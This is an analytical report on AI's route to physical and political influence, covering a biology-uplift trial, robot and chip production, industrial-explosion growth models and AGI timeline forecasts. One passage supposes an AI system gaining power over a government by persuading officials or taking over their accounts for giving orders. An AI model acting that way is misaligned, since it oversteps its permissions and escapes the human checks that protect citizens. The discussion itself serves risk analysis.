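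AI systems can also affect the physical world through people who follow their advice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a randomised trial how much AI advice helps people with little laboratory experience. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instruction in the techniques. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025, without the usual safety filters.

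Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the completion rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

The results for the smaller steps are more informative. Among people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

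Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to move the hands. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required exact technical details. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but more accurate answers won't give a novice the manual skill to carry them out. The trial is therefore little evidence that AI advice can quickly turn untrained people into skilled workers, though it is weaker evidence about models released since mid-2025 or workers who already have some of the skills.

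### How many robots there are and what they can do

Robots would let AI do physical work without relying on human hands. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many the world made in 2025:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
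| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Production of humanoids is growing fastest, but from a tiny base and for reasons that may not last. Denain and Rivière judge that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, so customers mainly buy them for research or marketing. Industrial arms have done precise work for decades, but mostly by repeating movements that engineers programmed. Newer systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This shows progress in handling varied objects, but doesn't show that a robot can do either job for a whole shift at the speed an employer needs.

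Prices for humanoid robots vary widely. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He expects mass production to bring this down because humanoids use parts similar to those in cars.

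Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in about six weeks if it replaced labour worth $30 an hour around the clock. The payback time depends on the robot's performance as much as its price. A $200,000 robot that did a quarter as much work would take about three years to pay for itself, if it lasted that long.

Some parts would also run short if demand jumped. Most robot joints need a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. The world makes about 3 million of one important kind each year, and a humanoid needs six, so current output could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, though many warehouse jobs don't require such hands.

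Reducers are easier to make than advanced chips because they don't need clean rooms or the same precision. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 and think a tenfold to thirtyfold increase is plausible if demand surges.

### The industrial explosion

Forethought argues that AI could set off an "industrial explosion" in stages. At first, AI directs human workers, so a factory can use people who would otherwise need years of training. Robots then take over the work, including building more robots. The limit on growth is then how fast factories, mines, power stations and robots can produce copies of themselves, rather than the number of workers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use this argument as part of their case that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

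The laboratory trial is a reason for caution about the first stage, but it does not test that stage directly, because the novices chose when to ask for help. An AI system in a factory could watch each movement through a camera and correct it immediately.

For the later stages, a simple formula gives the speed of growth:

g = (s/P)·e^(−g·B) − 1/L

Here g is the annual growth rate, and P is the payback time, the number of years the stock of machines and buildings takes to produce goods worth as much as itself. The economy invests a share s of its output in new equipment, which takes B years to build and lasts L years on average. The exponential term appears because equipment entering use today comes from the output of B years ago, when the economy was smaller.

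Suppose P is one year, everything goes into new equipment, building takes six months and equipment lasts ten years. At a growth rate of 0.63, the economy was only 73 per cent of its present size six months ago. It therefore adds 0.73 units of new equipment for each existing unit in a year, and 0.1 units wear out, which leaves growth of 0.63. The doubling time is 0.693/0.63, or 1.1 years. These values are only for illustration, but they show how much the other assumptions matter:

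| Share reinvested | Build time | Lifetime | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 10 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 10 years | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 10 years | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 3 years | 5.2 years |
| 20% | 6 months | 10 years | 7.6 years |

The last row is closest to how people use output now. Binder notes that today's economy consumes about four fifths of its output and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Building more factories makes little sense without people to work in them. If robots could do the work, owners would have a reason to reinvest much more.

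Binder's calculation tracks what about 400 US industries buy from each other and how much equipment each one uses. It assumes that AI can do all the work but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. He allows a month's delay for equipment and six months for buildings, and assumes that mining needs twice as much capital. Under these assumptions, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if it reinvests everything, or in about 2.2 years if people consume part of the output.

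*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gets a doubling time of four to eight months by allowing cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes in production. Shorter lifetimes slowed growth in the table above because the equipment cost just as much to make, so using shorter-lived equipment only helps if it is much cheaper to make.

These are top speeds for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* notes that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery to switch immediately. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

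### What wartime production shows

War has forced countries to expand production very quickly. Denain and Rivière compare growth before and after several wartime surges in demand. The last column converts the faster rate into a doubling time:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
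| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |

These figures support the claim that robot production could grow very fast once robots were useful. They are much weaker evidence that a whole economy could double every year. The United States could make tanks quickly because it already had car factories, steelworks and power stations, and could switch them from one product to another. An economy that keeps doubling has to build more steelworks and power stations too.

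Synthetic rubber is a better comparison because the industry started from almost nothing. It took four years to build, despite plentiful government money. But wartime factories needed human workers, a limit that capable robots would remove.

Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. If production grew as it did in past surges, it would reach 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. When they account for factories and parts, they consider 1.5–3 million a year clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible. Much of the first year would go into building capacity, since a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. Converting an existing car plant could take six to ten months.

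Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years of AI being able to do all human cognitive work. This forecast differs from Denain and Rivière's partly because they assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. But even 10 million robots working around the clock would replace only about 44 million full-time workers, and billions of people do physical work.

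### Materials and energy

Mining becomes harder as companies use up the best deposits. The average copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 but only about 0.5 per cent today, so a mine has to process four times as much rock for the same metal. Binder argues that even a large rise in mining costs would slow growth only slightly, because mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output. Manufacturers could also replace copper with aluminium in many electrical uses. He is more worried about oil, because quadrupling the economy with today's methods would use up most of the reserves.

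Energy is a stronger objection. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates how long each industry needs to produce enough to replace its own equipment and everything that went into it. Solar power takes about 1.6 years, longer than any other sector listed. If solar replaced fossil fuels, the economy's top growth rate would fall from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, and its doubling time would rise from about 7 months to 17. The queues for grid connections and turbines described earlier would add to the delay.

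The same analysis suggests that a solar power system designed only for rapid growth could double in nine days to about three weeks. This requires panels built to last just one year, abundant robot labour and solar cells that companies don't yet make at scale. The estimate covers only the limit set by energy, and Binder accepts that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might slow growth more.

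### Whether chips would be the limit

A commenter on Part 1 suggests that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that producers can make up for long delays by expanding earlier.

Chips can hold up growth even if they are a small share of the cost, because an economy can't finish robots or data centres without them. If a new chip factory takes four and a half years, as Epoch AI estimates, and the economy doubles every 1.2 years, the industry has to plan for about 13 times its current output. Investors would have to take that risk years in advance, as they do with today's chip factories.

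How much computing it takes to replace a worker is also very uncertain. Binder assumes that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers, or roughly $3,300 per worker. He finds that the economy still grows fast if robots and computing cost ten times as much. But his figure relies on an estimate of human brain performance whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If AI needed a hundred times as much compute, the hardware to replace each worker would cost about $330,000, almost five years' pay at the $70,000 a year he uses. Falling computing costs could close that gap, but only if the supply of chips kept up.

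### Permits, experiments and tasks that stay with people

An automated factory still needs land and permission to build. Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because a state or country that refused permission would see its neighbours get rich. This seems plausible over decades. Over a few years, however, much depends on the few places with the most suitable factories, grids and suppliers. Texas showed that even a state that had attracted many data centres can suddenly stop issuing permits.

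Some procedures have fixed lengths. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. Its meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and faster research wouldn't have shortened the notice period.

Experiments can't always go faster. Benjamin Jones expects this to slow fields such as drug development, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. Binder's calculation avoids this objection by assuming no new research beyond what is needed to automate human work. But developing robots that can do that work may require slow physical tests. Simulations can help engineers learn how a new robot knee wears after a year of use, but they may still have to run some knees for months.

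People might also keep some jobs. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to that task. The Full Takeoff Model makes the same calculation for AI that only keeps pace. The calculation ignores the time people need to retrain.

Together, these objections make a doubling within a year of the first capable robots unlikely, because factories, chips, permits and skills would all have to be ready in time. None of the objections shows that fast industrial growth is impossible.

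### Replacing workers and commanding them

AI can become powerful without an industrial explosion. A government already has an army, a tax office and a police force, so an AI system that guides its decisions can affect millions of people without new robots. The system could gain that position by being useful, persuading the people in charge, or taking over the accounts they use to give orders.

This kind of influence can arrive much faster than robots, but it depends on people continuing to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse an order, a court can block it, and a minister can stop taking the system's advice. These checks take time, and officials might have less of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare technological progress at ten times the normal speed to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Under that pressure, officials might accept advice they would otherwise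 question.

When machines replace workers, whoever controls the machines gains influence and no longer needs the workers' cooperation. Replacing workers takes years and millions of robots, and the factories are hard to hide, so others have time to respond. But the shift may be harder to reverse. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. Binder adds that governments have long needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave citizens some power over them. A government that got its income and its army from machines could ignore its people, as some rulers with large oil revenues already do.

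## Forecasts from expert judgement

No dataset covers the whole chain from money to influence, so forecasters use judgement where data is missing. Some break the chain into steps and estimate the chance that each one succeeds, while others ask a panel to predict dates. Executives who buy and sell AI hardware also have views on which input is scarcest.

### Ten steps to cheap AI labour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate a 0.4 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will transform the economy by 2043. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges gave chances of roughly 10 to 45 per cent.

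The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that people must already use it at scale, and they set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including any robot and a share of the training cost. An AI that wrote well-cited papers but was very expensive to run wouldn't count, and neither would robots that ran warehouses with hardly any people.

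Each probability in their list assumes that the steps above it have succeeded:

| Step by 2043 | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Nobody knows how yet |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Many skills need slow practice in the real world |
| Running AI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Brains may do far more computation than affordable chips |
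| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | Basic tasks remain unsolved after decades of work |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | AI might need up to a billion silicon wafers |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Governments may fear for jobs and security |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Advanced AI may warn people to slow down |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | China might invade Taiwan |
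| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Engineered viruses get easier to make |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | Investment could dry up |

The first five steps multiply to about 1.1 per cent, and the other five reduce that to 0.4 per cent.

The lowest probability, 16 per cent, comes from comparing computers with brains. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP a second, which is the theoretical performance of 100,000 to a million H100s. At $30,000 a chip, the hardware to match one worker would cost at least $3 billion. Binder's estimate in the previous section was about $3,300, roughly a million times less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that their figure could be far off, and put 80 per cent of their probability on AI needing between a ten-thousandth of a brain's computation and 10,000 times as much. They expect hardware efficiency to improve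 at most about a hundredfold within 15 years.

If a reader is more optimistic about fast learning and running costs, and raises the probabilities of those two steps to 80 and 60 per cent, the overall probability becomes 7.5 times as large, or 3 per cent. Even if both steps were certain, it would be only 6.2 per cent, because the other eight could still fail.

### Whether the multiplication is fair

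One objection is that the steps share causes. Two unrelated steps that each have a 50 per cent chance will both succeed 25 per cent of the time, but if the same breakthrough would bring about both, the chance is close to 50 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their estimates already allow for this because they are conditional probabilities. For example, they expect investors to build chip factories and power stations much faster in a world that already has the algorithms and cheap chips. Without that assumption, they would put the fifth step far below 46 per cent. They also think progress towards AGI makes war and regulation more likely.

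Judging each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened is the correct way to multiply the probabilities, but it is hard to do well. By these estimates, the first four steps have only a 2.3 per cent chance of all happening. A forecaster judging the fifth step has to imagine that unlikely world, but may still picture something closer to the present.

The order of the steps may also cause some obstacles to be counted twice. If the first five steps have all succeeded by 2043, no war or depression can have stopped them, but the last five steps may lower the probability for such events again. The calculation works if the first five probabilities assume a world without these disruptions, and according to a footnote in the essay, another order might make more sense in places. But removing the last five steps raises the result to only 1.1 per cent.

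A commenter in the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* objects that success in one area can make up for failure in another. The commenter illustrates this with the sum of five random quantities, which has a 50 per cent chance of being above average, although the chance that all five are above average is only about 3 per cent.

The essay accounts for some of this. Its cost estimate allows for better software making up for poor hardware, and AI that needs less computing also needs fewer new factories. The objection is stronger for learning and robots. The commenter argues that AI could become good at research first, then use that skill to solve the problems of physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply by pointing to self-driving cars, which need expensive practice on real roads because simulations are imperfect. Sanders is open to raising the 40 per cent estimate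 for fast learning, but notes that Allyn-Feuer is somewhat more pessimistic about this step.

Adding steps to the list also lowers the forecast. Ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each give a combined chance of only 11 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that their steps are general enough to cover any route to AGI. The commenter doubts that such a method would have done well on past technologies. Sanders has won prizes in forecasting tournaments, but their questions were about things like how efficient solar cells would be by a certain date, and he doesn't put much weight on his record.

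### What has changed since 2023

AI now does well on a wide range of text-based job tasks, which should raise the 60 per cent estimate for algorithms. The cost of running AI at a given level of performance has also fallen quickly. The software company that He and colleagues studied paid $856 a month per developer for Claude Code, or about $5 per working hour, though the tool did only part of each developer's job. Fast learning is harder to assess, because AI has improved most where a computer can check the answer. In the forum discussion, one of the essay's authors struggles to imagine how AI could become the world's best swimming teacher by practising on children.

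Computing power has grown quickly too, but the 46 per cent estimate was already based on much faster construction than in 2023. Robots remain far behind, since few of today's humanoids can do useful work.

Deliberate delay now looks more likely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

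Overall, these changes probably justify a figure well above 0.4 per cent. But 17 years is still a short time to build enough robots and chips to do nearly all human work for $25 an hour.

### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

Panel members can give a date without listing the steps that lead to it. This avoids the problems of multiplying the steps' probabilities, but makes it harder to see which bottleneck they have in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting competitions.

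The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039.

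The experts' figures imply roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, after allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century. Both are much higher than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 0.4 per cent by 2043, partly because the panel's definition doesn't require robots and allows a higher cost.

The medians also leave out a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

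The panel's forecast for data centres gives a better idea of where it expects a bottleneck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the total capacity of the world's data centres of at least 100 MW to grow from 36 GW in 2024 to 92 GW by 2030, or about 17 per cent a year. Epoch AI thinks AI data centres in the United States alone might need as much as 100 GW by then. The panel therefore seems to expect much slower construction than Epoch AI does, although the two figures cover different sets of data centres.

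### Forecasters who underestimated test scores

In the same survey, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 per cent meant solving five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

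AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

The 2026 panel may have made a similar mistake. It expected the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success to grow from 1.5 to about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. If that horizon doubled every seven months, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028 and the median expert in 2030.

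These errors all concern how compute turns into capability. They are good evidence that the panel is too cautious about test scores, but weaker evidence that it is too cautious about construction or the use of AI, because most of its forecasts on those two subjects can't be checked yet.

### Superforecasters and experts on a threefold acceleration

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent for experts and 8 per cent for superforecasters. Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to speed up that much, and that post-training was the part of AI development most likely to do so.

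The gap almost disappeared when participants assumed that AI could beat people at month-long, open-ended research projects. The medians were then 20.5 per cent for experts and 18 per cent for superforecasters, which suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about how soon AI would be able to do such research.

Their forecasts of what would happen next still differed widely. The survey asked about events such as a disaster on the scale of Covid, or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability for each event was over 18 per cent, while the superforecasters' was less than 0.5 per cent. The difference remained even on the assumption of a tenfold acceleration. Superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such extreme effects, so the larger disagreement was about turning capability into influence. With only 18 participants, a few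 people could change these medians a lot.

In November 2026, after studying Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, METR researchers estimated that the company's models' scores on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that METR was confident the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute and attributed most of it to AI.

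If Ho and colleagues are also right that progress almost doubled in speed in April 2024, Anthropic's progress is now more than three times as fast as it was before then. That pace would meet the survey's definition if it lasted two years. But the earlier speed-up is uncertain, and METR's estimate covers only one company.

### Dates that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project's forecasters combine their models with judgement, and their dates have changed several times:

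| Published | Milestone | Central forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 or 2028 | First models |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2029 | Revised model |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | May 2031 | New model of how AI speeds up research |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | No shared date; one forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
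| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |

The first two rows are model results for one forecaster, Eli Lifland, from AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). The 80 per cent interval for the May forecast ran from 2026 to 2052. The third row's date comes from the Japanese editor Isshiki (一色, 2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), that delay came more from changes to the model than from new evidence. A date that moves by several years mainly because the model changed is very uncertain.

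The fourth row comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives each forecaster's view separately. One of them lowered the model's 70 per cent to 60 per cent because it seemed too confident. The update also explains a simple method based on coding speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that AI makes coding at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expects the gain to double every five months and thinks the Automated Coder corresponds to coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. If AI currently makes coding only 1.2 times as fast, the date moves to spring 2029. The method relies partly on what Anthropic employees report about their productivity, and people have badly misjudged their own productivity before.

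The November forecast is a bigger change than it looks in the table, because a system that can take over AI research is harder to build than one that can take over coding. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Lifland's median for AI taking over AI research had been about 2030. All the project's forecasters now expect it in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Mowshowitz puts the chance of this a little below 50 per cent.

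Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't judge how carefully METR ruled them out.

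Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends predict. He finds that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. Naam's evidence is closer to real work than METR's, but METR's covers a company on which he has little data. Naam and METR could both be right if models are improving faster on tests than at messy research.

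The project's record is better than most, though its members and friends did much of the assessment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a contributor to the scenario, praises Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for anticipating much of the next four years. The errors it lists include expecting US limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, when they came in late 2022, and predicting AI propaganda that didn't appear. In August 2026, the project judged that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. It had wrongly expected China to merge its AI projects by then.

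Other close observers were too cautious. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A forecaster who now works at METR writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her January predictions for software engineering looked much too conservative a month later.

### What executives call the tightest constraint

Executives know their own supply problems better than outside forecasters do, but they also have reasons to emphasise some problems over others. Their statements since 2024 name several different constraints:

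| Date | Speaker | Constraint | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Energy, as the chip shortage eased | Wants power and permits for data centres |
| Late 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Buildings with power | Has to explain unmet demand to investors |
| Early 2026 | Sarah Friar, OpenAI | Compute | Raises money to buy more of it |
| Early 2026 | SK Hynix and Micron | Memory | Gain from high prices |
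| November 2026 | CoreWeave's chief executive | Supply, since it could sell all its capacity immediately | Needs lenders to believe in demand |
| November 2026 | CoreWeave's finance chief | Cost of borrowing | Wants cheaper finance |
| November 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Future demand, since suppliers are counting on the same few buyers | Buys chips, so would gain from a glut |

Zuckerberg made his comment in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he said that energy would limit data centres before money did.

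The memory shortage was a real change, as the jump in prices showed. Microsoft's problem changed much less, because late construction was still holding back its spending about a year after Nadella complained about buildings.

The November statements came at almost the same time, so they differ mostly because the speakers were discussing different things. CoreWeave's chief executive was talking about capacity he could sell that day, and Altman about factories that won't be ready for years, so both can be right.

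None of these executives named customers' ability to check and use AI's work as the main constraint, though it limited output in the software studies. An AI company has little reason to tell investors that its customers can't make full use of what they already buy.

### Clark's 60 per cent and Ord's slowdown

The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave AI about a 30 per cent chance of developing its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He also argues that the cost of using AI is rising exponentially, and that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as people.

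They disagree mainly about how compute turns into capability. If progress depends on ever more chips for experiments, it will slow when companies can no longer increase their spending so quickly. If AI researchers can learn much more from the same chips, progress could continue or even speed up. Clark's forecast fits more easily with the second possibility, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown. AI could do all the work on its successor and still make slower progress each year, because the remaining improvements are harder to find or too expensive to test.

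METR's findings at Anthropic give Clark's view some support, because progress sped up although training compute didn't grow any faster. But Anthropic may have had much more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, so the findings don't show that AI labour replaced chips. A better test would be whether progress keeps its pace at a company whose total compute has stopped growing.
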